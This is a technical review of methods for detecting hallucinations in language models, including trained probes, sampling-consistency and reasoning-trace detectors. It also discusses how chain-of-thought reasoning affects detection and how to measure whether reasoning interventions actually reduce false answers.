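The trained probe has its largest lead on tool use, where the model has to write a correct call to an outside program. SelfCheckGPT matches the probe on summaries, and EigenScore matches it on code. No detector in the table scores above 0.63 on summaries or 0.68 on code, so it hardly matters which family is ahead on those tasks.

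Averaging scores across models hides large differences between them. On scientific reasoning, perplexity's score ranged from 0.51 with Llama-3.2-3B to 0.65 with Qwen3-8B. On school maths, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.61 with Qwen3-14B.

The lowest AUROCs are probably overstated. *OpenHalDet* uses the test answers to decide whether a high or a low score means "hallucination", so it reports an AUROC of 0.40, from a detector that ranks answers backwards, as 0.60. Some test sets are also tiny. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has 33 scored answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.78 on them has a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94.

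The semantic entropy column probably understates the method's performance because of the sample weighting described above. The problem is worst for long outputs, whose log-likelihoods can differ by much more than 5.

### False answers that every sample repeats

Averages over all errors don't show much about how well a detector catches errors that a model repeats consistently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAC3* that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. When they asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is prime, it repeatedly said no, which is wrong. One answer gave 7 and 13 as divisors, and another gave 7 and 19. A detector that compares only the verdicts would still find perfect agreement.

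A model can also give inconsistent answers to a question it can answer correctly. In another example, ChatGPT correctly answered a question about US senators at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A self-consistency detector would flag the correct answer because the samples disagree with it.

Rewording a question can expose some repeated errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, ChatGPT answered yes. Their SAC³ method, which combines rewordings with a second model, reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77 on two sets of open questions, 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than self-consistency alone.

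It reached 0.99 and 0.97 on yes-or-no questions, but the prime-number test, at least, was too easy. Every number in it was prime and every hallucinated answer was a prewritten "no", so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging every "no".

Token probabilities have largely the same weakness, because sampling draws from the same probabilities that perplexity and φ use. If a model gives a false one-token answer a probability of 0.95, five samples will all repeat it 77% of the time. The answer's perplexity is 1.05, about as low as for a well-known fact. Gabriel and Wang therefore don't expect φ to catch falsehoods that the model states with high confidence.

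Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, looked for a signal that survives when the model is confident. They suggest that a model learns a solid fact from many contexts, so small disturbances barely affect it, whereas a memorised error is fragile. Their method takes the main name in an answer and computes a gradient, which describes how the weights in the model's last block would have to change to make that name more probable. It then adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes the gradient again:

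score = ‖g_clean‖ · (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

Here ‖g_clean‖ is the length of the original gradient, and the cosine is 1 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. If the length is 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.4 gives a score of 1.2. A high score suggests a hallucination. The method generates no further answers, so it is closer to inference-based detection than to self-consistency.

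Liew and colleagues tested it on questions for which five samples largely agreed in meaning. They used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three question sets and labelled the answers with BERTScore.

| Detector | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.54–0.66 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.50–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.58–0.76 |
| Gradient method | 0.70–0.78 |

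The gradient method was best in all six settings, though in one its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of discrete semantic entropy (0.766 versus 0.761). The second score is odd, because if all the samples for each question had agreed, discrete semantic entropy would be zero for every question and its AUROC would be 0.5. The samples must therefore have disagreed on some questions, which makes the errors in this test easier to detect than errors repeated in every sample.

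The labels are another weakness. Janiak and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts less than ROUGE did. Liew and colleagues also warn that their method may flag rare facts, which a model may have memorised from only a few examples.

The theory behind the method is incomplete too. It assumes that the original gradient is zero, which would make the score always zero. The experiments support the method better than the derivation does.

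Trained probes might avoid this blindness, since they can use information in the hidden states that never reaches the output probabilities. Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, give this some support. Averaged over the four models in *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA scored 0.78 on TruthfulQA, SelfCheckGPT with NLI 0.67, perplexity 0.62 and semantic entropy 0.57. But SAPLMA was trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned what a typical misconception looks like. The test by Liew and colleagues would have given more direct evidence if it had included a trained probe.

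### Choosing by access and cost

*OpenHalDet* timed its detectors on 100 questions with Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds and SAPLMA 4.6, while SelfCheckGPT with NLI took 441 seconds because of its five extra samples. The time grows with the size of the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT with ten samples takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt on a 70B model.

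These timings leave out the time needed to label answers for the probe. The timing runs used at most 100 questions per dataset, about 60 of them for training, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 for both perplexity and SelfCheckGPT. With the full training sets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 on the same four datasets, higher than the other two methods in those runs. The small runs had only about 20 test questions per dataset, so their figures are rough, but a probe needs more than a few dozen labelled answers.

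A trained probe is a good first choice when the model's hidden states and plenty of labelled answers from the same kind of task are available, especially for factual questions, tool use or long answers full of names. If token probabilities are available but labels are not, perplexity or φ is a sensible first choice for short factual answers. Semantic entropy is worth the extra computation if it does better on a small labelled test, as it did for Janiak and colleagues with Mistral-7B.

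When only the model's text is available, SelfCheckGPT is usually better than asking the model for its confidence, at least for the small models in *OpenHalDet*. None of these detectors is accurate enough to replace checking a summary against its source or running generated code. Checking with a second model or an outside source is also safer when a model is likely to repeat a common misconception.

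This advice is based on results from fairly old and mostly small models. Liew and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Most of the other results come from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models released in 2024. The newest models in *OpenHalDet* and *PARALLAX*, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, came out in the first half of 2025.

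## What does step-by-step reasoning do to each signal?

Step-by-step reasoning usually makes a language model's answers more accurate, but it often makes the remaining errors harder to detect. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model was asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It wrongly answered "during the summer", and a detector gave this a high hallucination score. When the model reasoned step by step, it gave the same answer, but the score was only average. Neither family of detectors is clearly more robust to this effect.

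### Confidence after reasoning

The effect is easiest to see on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Cheng and colleagues had models answer directly, then again after writing up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and recorded the probability of each letter both times.

The AUROC of the token probabilities fell with step-by-step reasoning in all 18 comparisons across two models, three question sets and three ways of prompting for reasoning. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, reasoning raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, but AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.642. With the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.6% and AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.761.

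This is probably because the model has already written its conclusion by the time it picks a letter. If the trace ends by arguing for B, B gets nearly all the probability, whether or not the argument is sound. The entropy over the options fell by 87% for the DeepSeek model on MMLU. Before reasoning, its wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than its right ones, but afterwards both were high. AUROC may also have fallen partly because the model gets different questions wrong after reasoning.

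The DeepSeek model's gain in accuracy is somewhat inflated because Cheng and colleagues got its direct answers by forcing it to skip the reasoning it was trained to do.

### Are consistency detectors more robust?

The main experiment in the same paper covers eight detectors, four models, three sets of factual questions and one set of news summaries. With three separate prompts, Cheng and colleagues asked the models simply to think step by step, to split the question into subproblems, or to do as much as possible in each step. They labelled the answers in two ways, by matching the wording of a reference and by comparing meanings. The paper reports results for 726 of the 768 configurations, because it includes only 54 of the 96 for verbalised confidence. AUROC fell in 440 of the 726, or 61%.

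Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency-based detectors are more robust than those based on internal states or self-evaluation. They illustrate this with a question about Walter Matthau's first film. After reasoning, the model gave a wrong answer, cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and raised its stated confidence from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct film still appeared in 3 of the 15 samples drawn for EigenScore and 1 of the 20 drawn for SelfCheckGPT. This is weak evidence of robustness, because if the other 19 samples all repeated the wrong film, SelfCheckGPT would give it a score of about 0.05, which indicates a low risk of hallucination.

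The table below shows how often each detector's AUROC fell and how much it changed on average, both calculated from the results in the paper's appendix.

| Detector | Generations | Falls out of 96 | Average AUROC without reasoning | Average change | Average change, DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | One | 41 | 0.604 | +0.012 | −0.004 |
| EigenScore | Several | 48 | 0.629 | +0.002 | −0.017 |
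| Hidden score | One | 53 | 0.586 | 0.000 | −0.009 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Several | 56 | 0.608 | −0.012 | −0.031 |
| Perplexity | One | 64 | 0.647 | −0.009 | −0.013 |
| SelfCheckGPT (prompting) | Several | 68 | 0.619 | −0.028 | −0.040 |

These results don't support the claim about consistency. The attention score, which needs only one generation, fell least often and gained most on average. SelfCheckGPT with NLI fell less often than perplexity but lost slightly more on average. On the DeepSeek model, the only one of the four trained to reason, every single-generation detector in the table lost less than every detector that compares samples.

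The claim about self-evaluation has stronger support. Verbalised confidence fell in 42 of 54 reported configurations, and the average change across all 54 was a drop of 0.038. The version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model for its verdict also did badly.

Most of the average changes are tiny compared with the changes for individual models and tasks. On HaluEval, with labels based on meaning, the attention score fell from 0.728 to about 0.51 for the DeepSeek model under all three prompts. On PopQA, with labels based on wording, it rose from 0.519 to as much as 0.639 for Llama-3.1-70B. SelfCheckGPT with NLI varied just as much, so a detector's average change is a poor predictor of how it will behave with a particular model and task.

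Cheng and colleagues also say that advanced detectors normally beat perplexity but lose much of this lead when the model reasons. But in their appendix, perplexity had the highest average of the six detectors even without reasoning.

The measurements have two problems. First, the labels depend on how answers are judged. With Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the plain step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 30% to 37% when answers were judged by wording, but from 40% to 77% when they were judged by meaning, so the detectors faced very different sets of errors under the two rules. Second, no AUROC in the appendix is below 0.5, although many are within 0.02 of it. Cheng and colleagues probably reported whichever direction of each score worked better, as *OpenHalDet* did. If so, a detector whose AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.44 would show no change.

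Consistency-based signals fared better in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four question sets, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Averaged over the four sets, reasoning lowered the AUROC of length-normalised entropy from 0.75 to 0.69 and that of P(True) from 0.77 to 0.75. It raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.75 to 0.76 and that of SelfCheckGPT with NLI from 0.62 to 0.76.

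Part of SelfCheckGPT's large gain may come from a change in what the test compared. It compared whole outputs when the model didn't reason step by step, but only final answers when it did, and those are probably shorter and easier to match. The result also comes from a single model, but it suggests that agreement between final answers can remain useful when their probabilities have become less informative.

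### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answer

Sampled outputs can give the same answer for different reasons. In an example from Wang, Su and colleagues, three of four outputs from a small reasoning model named New York City in their answers, but their reasoning traces differed and contained unsupported claims. Their detector, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), therefore compares traces as well as answers.

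Long traces contain false starts and repetition, so RACE first condenses each one to the steps that lead to its answer. For this it uses an 8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of other traces. The condensed versions average about 85 to 100 tokens. RACE then checks each step of the main trace against N sampled traces:

trace inconsistency = Σ_j w_j · (1/N) Σ_i contradiction(step j, trace i)

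An NLI model estimates the probability of a contradiction. Each step j has a weight w_j that depends on how strongly the answer's tokens attend to that step, and the weights add up to one. Suppose three steps have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and average contradiction probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The inconsistency is the weighted sum, 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.33.

RACE adds three other scores to this one, all with equal weight. The first is a variant of semantic entropy computed on the final answers. The second is a model's uncertainty about the sampled answers after it reads the main trace. This uncertainty should be high if the trace doesn't support the answers. The third is the share of names and other entities in the original trace that the condensed version leaves out. If a trace mentions ten entities and the condensed version keeps six, this score is 0.4. The idea is that a model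 exploring many dead ends is more likely to be guessing.

Wang, Su and colleagues tested RACE with five samples per question on six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. A separate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled the answers by comparing them with references. RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, with scores from 0.72 to 0.91. Its average was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the semantic entropy variant alone.

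Comparing traces works much better after they are condensed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, comparing the original traces gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on five of the models. Comparing the condensed traces gave 0.75 to 0.80, which was better than any of the other three scores alone. The entity score barely helped, since removing it lowered the AUROC by less than 0.005.

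However, the model that condenses a trace also receives the final answer and is asked to find the steps that lead to it. Two condensed traces may therefore contradict each other just because their answers differ. If so, the measured agreement between traces partly reflects agreement between answers.

RACE adds little delay if the samples run in parallel. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one answer took 30.9 seconds, and the answer plus its samples took 43.3 seconds. Condensing and scoring added 2.9 seconds.

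### Removing the answer from the test

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026) introduces two tests of whether a detector responds to the reasoning or just to the final answer. FORCE replaces every sample's final answer with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Both leave the rest of the trace unchanged and keep each response's original label, so a response that was wrong still counts as wrong after FORCE corrects its answer.

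Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error and concludes "Final Answer: 40" when the correct answer is 25. FORCE changes the last line to 25, and REMOVE deletes it. The error remains in the reasoning in both cases, so a detector that responds to the reasoning should still flag the response.

Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the tests to eight detectors, using ten samples per question from each of five models. The benchmarks cover object tracking, graduate-level science, competition maths and causal reasoning. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models, for all four benchmarks and for the maths benchmark (MATH-500) alone.

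| Detector | FORCE, all | REMOVE, all | FORCE, maths | REMOVE, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of the answer | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy (rescaled) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RACE | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| NLI non-contradiction | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
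| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TRACT | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Exact repetition and semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE with every model on every benchmark. This was unavoidable because ten identical answers give the same score for every question. The result confirms that these detectors, as implemented here, depend only on the answers, though their designers never claimed otherwise.

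The result is more damaging for RACE, which is designed to assess reasoning. With Gemma-3-27B, it scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE on the science questions, and 0.76 and 0.55 on object tracking. One of its four scores is meant to catch mismatches such as wrong reasoning followed by a right answer, so RACE should have done well under FORCE. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed the science traces to each detector one step at a time, RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

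Detectors that compare the samples' text using NLI or embeddings still performed somewhat better than chance on maths. They must respond to something in the reasoning traces there, because the final answers are all the same under FORCE. On the other three benchmarks, these detectors were close to chance on average.

TRACT, a detector by Zollicoffer and colleagues, uses eleven simple features of the sampled traces, such as the frequency of self-directed questions, whether hedging words become more frequent, and how much vocabulary the traces share at their midpoints and ends. It removes the answer announcements before computing these features, so its stability between the two tests is largely to be expected. Its AUROC of 0.67 is better evidence that traces contain signs of error beyond the announced answer.

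Even so, the answer may still be in the trace. A trace often states its result in an ordinary step, such as "Therefore, the remaining amount is 12", before giving it as the final answer. Neither test changes that step, so the answer could still affect the TRACT feature that compares the words in the traces' last steps. Leftover answers could also explain how semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.80 on maths under REMOVE with two of the models.

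The labels record only whether the original answer was right, so a lucky answer from faulty reasoning counts as correct. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept that passing both tests doesn't prove a detector checks the logic. The tests can reveal dependence on the final answer, but a detector could pass by responding to style. The study included no detectors based on token probabilities or hidden states, so it can't show whether inference-based detection depends less on the answer.

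### Scoring each step as the model writes

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect hallucinations in a reasoning trace while the model is still writing it. One probe estimates whether the current step, a single sentence, introduces false or unsupported information. Another estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong overall. The two estimates can differ because a correct sentence may build on an earlier mistake, and a model may make a mistake and then fix it.

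To represent a step, they average the hidden states of its tokens, giving later tokens more weight. For a step of L tokens, the weight of token j is proportional to

exp((j − 1) / (L − 1))

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Averaging over the whole trace would work less well, because each new sentence changes the average less and less as the trace gets longer.

The second probe receives this representation and the first probe's score. Its training includes a penalty for reacting too slowly to a bad step:

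penalty = max(0, step score − prefix score)² · (step score)²

The "prefix" is everything written so far. A step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.4 give a penalty of 0.20, while scores of 0.3 and 0.1 give only 0.004, so weak alarms have little effect. There is no penalty when the prefix score is higher than the step score, because one good sentence doesn't necessarily repair the reasoning before it.

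Lu and colleagues collected about 200,000 steps from three models and used Claude 4.5 to label each step and prefix. The table shows AUROCs for their probes and for two earlier methods trained on the same labels.

| Model | Single steps | SAPLMA, single steps | Prefixes, all positions | Prefix at the final step | LLM-Check, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
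| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Single-generation detectors worked poorly on the DeepSeek model in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who did not test trained probes. An AUROC of 0.92 at the final step suggests that the model's hidden states still contain plenty of information about errors after long reasoning, even if fixed formulas such as the hidden score fail to extract it. The comparison is loose because the questions and labels were different.

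Bad steps become harder to pick out as a trace goes on. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for single steps fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the trace to 0.82 in the last. Lu and colleagues think that the accumulated context hides new errors. In the traces they examined closely, the prefix score rose quickly after a mistake but fell only after several correct steps. A system that stopped the model at the first high prefix score could therefore interrupt its recovery.

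The labels probably make the task easier than it would be in practice. The labelling took into account whether the final answer was right, so the labels of earlier steps may partly reflect how the trace ended. Lu and colleagues also removed traces that seemed logically inconsistent, including some in which the model abruptly recovered from an error. It would be useful to know how the probes handle such cases, because reasoning interventions partly aim to produce sudden corrections.

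### More samples or a closer look at one trace

Sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because a single trace can run to thousands of tokens. The first few samples seem to bring most of the benefit. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Averaged over the three models, one series of scores rises from 66.6 to 73.2 and then 75.5, and a stronger series rises from 80.2 to 81.5 and then 82.0. The stronger series starts above where the weaker one ends, which suggests that a better way of estimating uncertainty can help more than extra samples.

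Companies that offer reasoning models online often hide the token probabilities of the reasoning, and some show only a summary of the trace. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose a detector that needs only the visible text of one generation. It counts expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and signs of checking, such as "let me check":

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checks + 1)

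Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2. With five checks, the ratio falls to 1, on the assumption that the extra checks resolve some of the doubts. Wording that signals doubt differs between models, so the method builds a separate word list for each model from 90 traces. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

The full SelfDoubt score combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence. It is the number of standard deviations the confidence lies above its average, minus the same measure for the ratio. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. For example, if a trace's confidence and ratio are both one standard deviation above average, the doubt suggested by the high ratio cancels out the high confidence, and the score is 0.

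Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. SelfDoubt had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy with ten samples, and its AUROC was higher in 17 of the 21 model and question-set pairs. It was no better than semantic entropy for deciding which answers to withhold, as measured by average accuracy across all possible thresholds, but it used about a tenth of the compute.

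The 25% of traces that contained no hedges led to correct answers 96.1% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for all traces. By contrast, *Wrong with Confidence* found that 40.2% of answers without a hedge were wrong. The models and questions differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that a model expresses doubts in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer.

Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent errors, attributed 46 of them to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, and raised the 96.1% to 99.4%. They don't report a similar check of the answers marked correct, some of which may also be wrong if the answer keys contain mistakes.

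Three of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are closed and show only summaries of their reasoning. On these three, SelfDoubt's AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.720 for semantic entropy. A simpler score that combines stated confidence with the length of the visible trace reached 0.788, but its lead over SelfDoubt is not statistically significant. Counting hedges therefore has no clear advantage over measuring length on these models, where a text-only detector is most needed.

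The summaries also vary a lot between companies. More than half of Claude's and Grok's summaries contained no hedges, and 98% and 95% of the answers accompanying them, respectively, were correct. Only 7 of Gemini's 775 summaries contained no hedges, and 4 of those 7 answers were correct. A hedge count on a closed model depends on how the company summarizes the reasoning as well as on how the model reasons, so a change in the summaries could break the detector even if the model stayed the same.

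## What must a test of a reasoning intervention measure?

A test of a reasoning intervention should measure how the intervention changes the share of false answers to the same questions. A detector can help estimate this change, but neither lower detector scores nor a higher AUROC proves that the answers improved.

### Kinds of reasoning intervention

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing hallucinations without retraining the model. It sorts the methods by what they change: the evidence in the prompt, the token probabilities, the hidden states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision to answer. Reasoning interventions act earlier than methods that revise a draft or withhold an answer, which mostly act after the reasoning is over.

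The most direct reasoning interventions rewrite or insert a step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), one experiment cut a model's reasoning trace partway, added a step written by another model, and let the first model continue. In one problem, a 5 was placed in front of a two-digit number, and the inserted step wrote the result as 500 + 10a + b. The model output "Wait", concluded that the step was correct, and continued.

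Inserting a prompt partway through a model's reasoning influences the next step without supplying its content. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes inserting statements of uncertainty as percentages to steer a model away from an incorrect line of reasoning.

Retrieval between reasoning steps lets a model search for facts as it finds it needs them. To find where the director of *Jaws* was born, it must first identify the director. Huang warns that if it names the wrong person, the later searches can lead to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

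Steering changes the hidden states directly. A common method averages the hidden states for two contrasting sets of examples, such as true and false statements, and takes the difference as a direction v. During generation it adds this direction to the hidden state h with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Another kind of intervention generates several candidates for the next step and keeps one. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts the candidates with different trigger phrases, such as "Wait" for a check or "Putting it together" for a summary. It then selects a candidate by combining low perplexity with a measure of how much the model's predictions change between its early layers and its last. Because the method favours low perplexity, the trace's perplexity may fall even if the answers don't improve.

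### The change in false answers

The simplest measure is the false rate with the intervention minus the false rate without it. Answering the same questions in both conditions also shows where the change comes from:

| | Correct with intervention | False with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | n₁₁ | n₁₀ |
| False without it | n₀₁ | n₀₀ |

Huang proposes three figures for N questions:

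accuracy change = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / N

repair rate = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)

harm rate = n₁₀ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are false at first. One intervention corrects 20 of them and makes no right answers false. Another corrects 30 but makes 10 right answers false. Both leave 20 false answers, but the second has a harm rate of 17% (10 of the 60 answers that were right), which might be unacceptable in a medical system.

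With random sampling, some answers change even without an intervention. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a second attempt will often turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, which can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. Running the model twice without the intervention shows how many of these changes to expect by chance. Von Recum and colleagues instead sampled eight continuations of each altered trace and checked whether at least five reached the right answer.

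The choice of questions also limits what a test can show. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, which makes sense for studying robustness but leaves no wrong answers for an intervention to correct. Testing only on questions the model got wrong can overstate the intervention's benefit, because some answers will be correct on a second attempt even without it.

If an intervention aims to reduce false steps, a study should report the number of false steps per question as well as the false-step rate. Adding ten true but trivial steps to a trace with 2 false steps out of 10 lowers the rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything.

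### Why AUROC can fall when answers improve

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are false. A detector gives 20 of the false answers a score of 0.9 and the other 20, along with every true answer, a score of 0.2. Half of the false answers outrank every true answer and the other half tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An intervention then corrects the 20 suspicious answers, which were the only errors the detector could find. They now score 0.2, like the other true answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because all 100 answers have the same score.

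A useless intervention could produce the same detector results by making the 20 suspicious answers look ordinary while leaving them false:

| | False answers | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious answers corrected | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Suspicious answers only made to look ordinary | 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Researchers need ground-truth labels because they can't tell the last two rows apart using the detector's scores. AUROC can also rise when answers get worse. If an intervention reversed the correction by making 20 true answers false, and the detector's scores reflected the change, accuracy would fall to 60% and AUROC would rise to 0.75.

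*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) explains that AUROCs for error detection aren't comparable between models, because each model makes its own errors and detecting them is therefore a different problem. The same holds for one model before and after an intervention.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends a risk-coverage curve instead, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted. In the example, this curve shows the improvement that AUROC does not. Accepting the 80 least suspicious answers gives an error rate of 25% before the successful intervention and about 20% after it, while accepting all 100 gives 40% before and 20% after.

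In practice, AUROC may not systematically favour inaccurate models. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 523 image classifiers. But with a correlation this low, a change in AUROC is almost no guide to accuracy.

A high AUROC also does not mean that the signal can be used to repair the errors it detects. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that detected wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.95, but all four interventions they tried failed.

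### Thresholds set before the intervention

Researchers can count the answers that score above a threshold instead of labelling every answer, but only if the threshold means the same thing in both conditions. An intervention can change an answer's score without changing whether the answer is true. When von Recum and colleagues rephrased traces while preserving their meaning, 7.6% of sentences in the continuations expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unaltered traces. Accuracy fell, but a detector that counts hedges would probably have rated the answers as more reliable.

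Suppose a detector flags a share s of the false answers and leaves a share c of the true answers unflagged. If f is the false rate, the share of all answers it flags is

p = s·f + (1 − c)(1 − f)

Solving for f gives a corrected estimate:

f = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language models that grade answers. It estimates s and c from human-labeled answers. The arithmetic is the same for a hallucination detector with a threshold.

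The labelled answers have to come from both conditions. In the example below, an intervention corrects nothing but makes all the answers look more reliable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True false rate | 40% | 40% |
| False answers flagged | 80% | 50% |
| True answers flagged | 10% | 5% |
| All answers flagged | 38% | 23% |
| Estimated false rate, using the "before" error rates | 40% | 19% |
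| Estimated false rate, using each condition's own error rates | 40% | 40% |

Here, correcting with the old error rates exaggerates the apparent improvement. The share of flagged answers falls by 15 points and the "corrected" false rate falls by 21 points, although nothing has improved.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler compared two models, but an intervention could create the same problem when one model is tested with and without it.

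Separate calibration removes this bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the same correction with separate error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, another method in the study, starts from the labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust the result. For a hallucination detector, it would be:

estimate = false share of labelled answers + λ × (flagged share of unlabelled answers − flagged share of labelled answers)

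The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the detector is uninformative. In the biology comparison, the PPI++ estimate had the correct sign, but at 14.9 points it was about three times the true difference.

Sometimes the detector isn't worth using. Suppose researchers label 200 random answers in each condition of the example above and run the detector on an unlimited number of others. According to the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, the corrected difference has a 95% margin of about ±13 points. Comparing only the labelled answers gives a margin of about ±10 points.

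If the detector will stay in use after the intervention, it may also need a new threshold. The researchers can choose one using labelled answers from the new condition, for example by again allowing false alarms on 10% of true answers. Even if the detector's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of flagged answers will be false when false answers become rarer. With the "before" error rates in the table, 84% of flagged answers are false when 40% of all answers are false, but only 67% are false when 20% of all answers are.

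### When a changed step leaves the answer unchanged

A study should label the steps and the answers separately, because an intervention can correct one without correcting the other. In the bike trip problem, the model ignored the second stop and answered 40 instead of 25. An intervention could insert the correct statement that the second stop is at mile 45, and the model might still answer 40. The model might also answer 25 but leave the faulty subtraction in its trace, a mismatch that the FORCE test creates artificially.

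One reason for such mismatches is that the model may settle on an answer long before its trace ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence that causes this jump the commitment boundary. It often came after 13% to 23% of the trace with Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% with gpt-oss-20b.

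They then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

Changing half the numbers after the boundary altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in concluding that steps after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer. Their comparison also favours that conclusion, because they kept the earlier reasoning intact when they tested later numbers but deleted everything after the boundary when they tested earlier ones. Still, an intervention late in a trace is less likely to change the answer, so researchers should report where they intervened.

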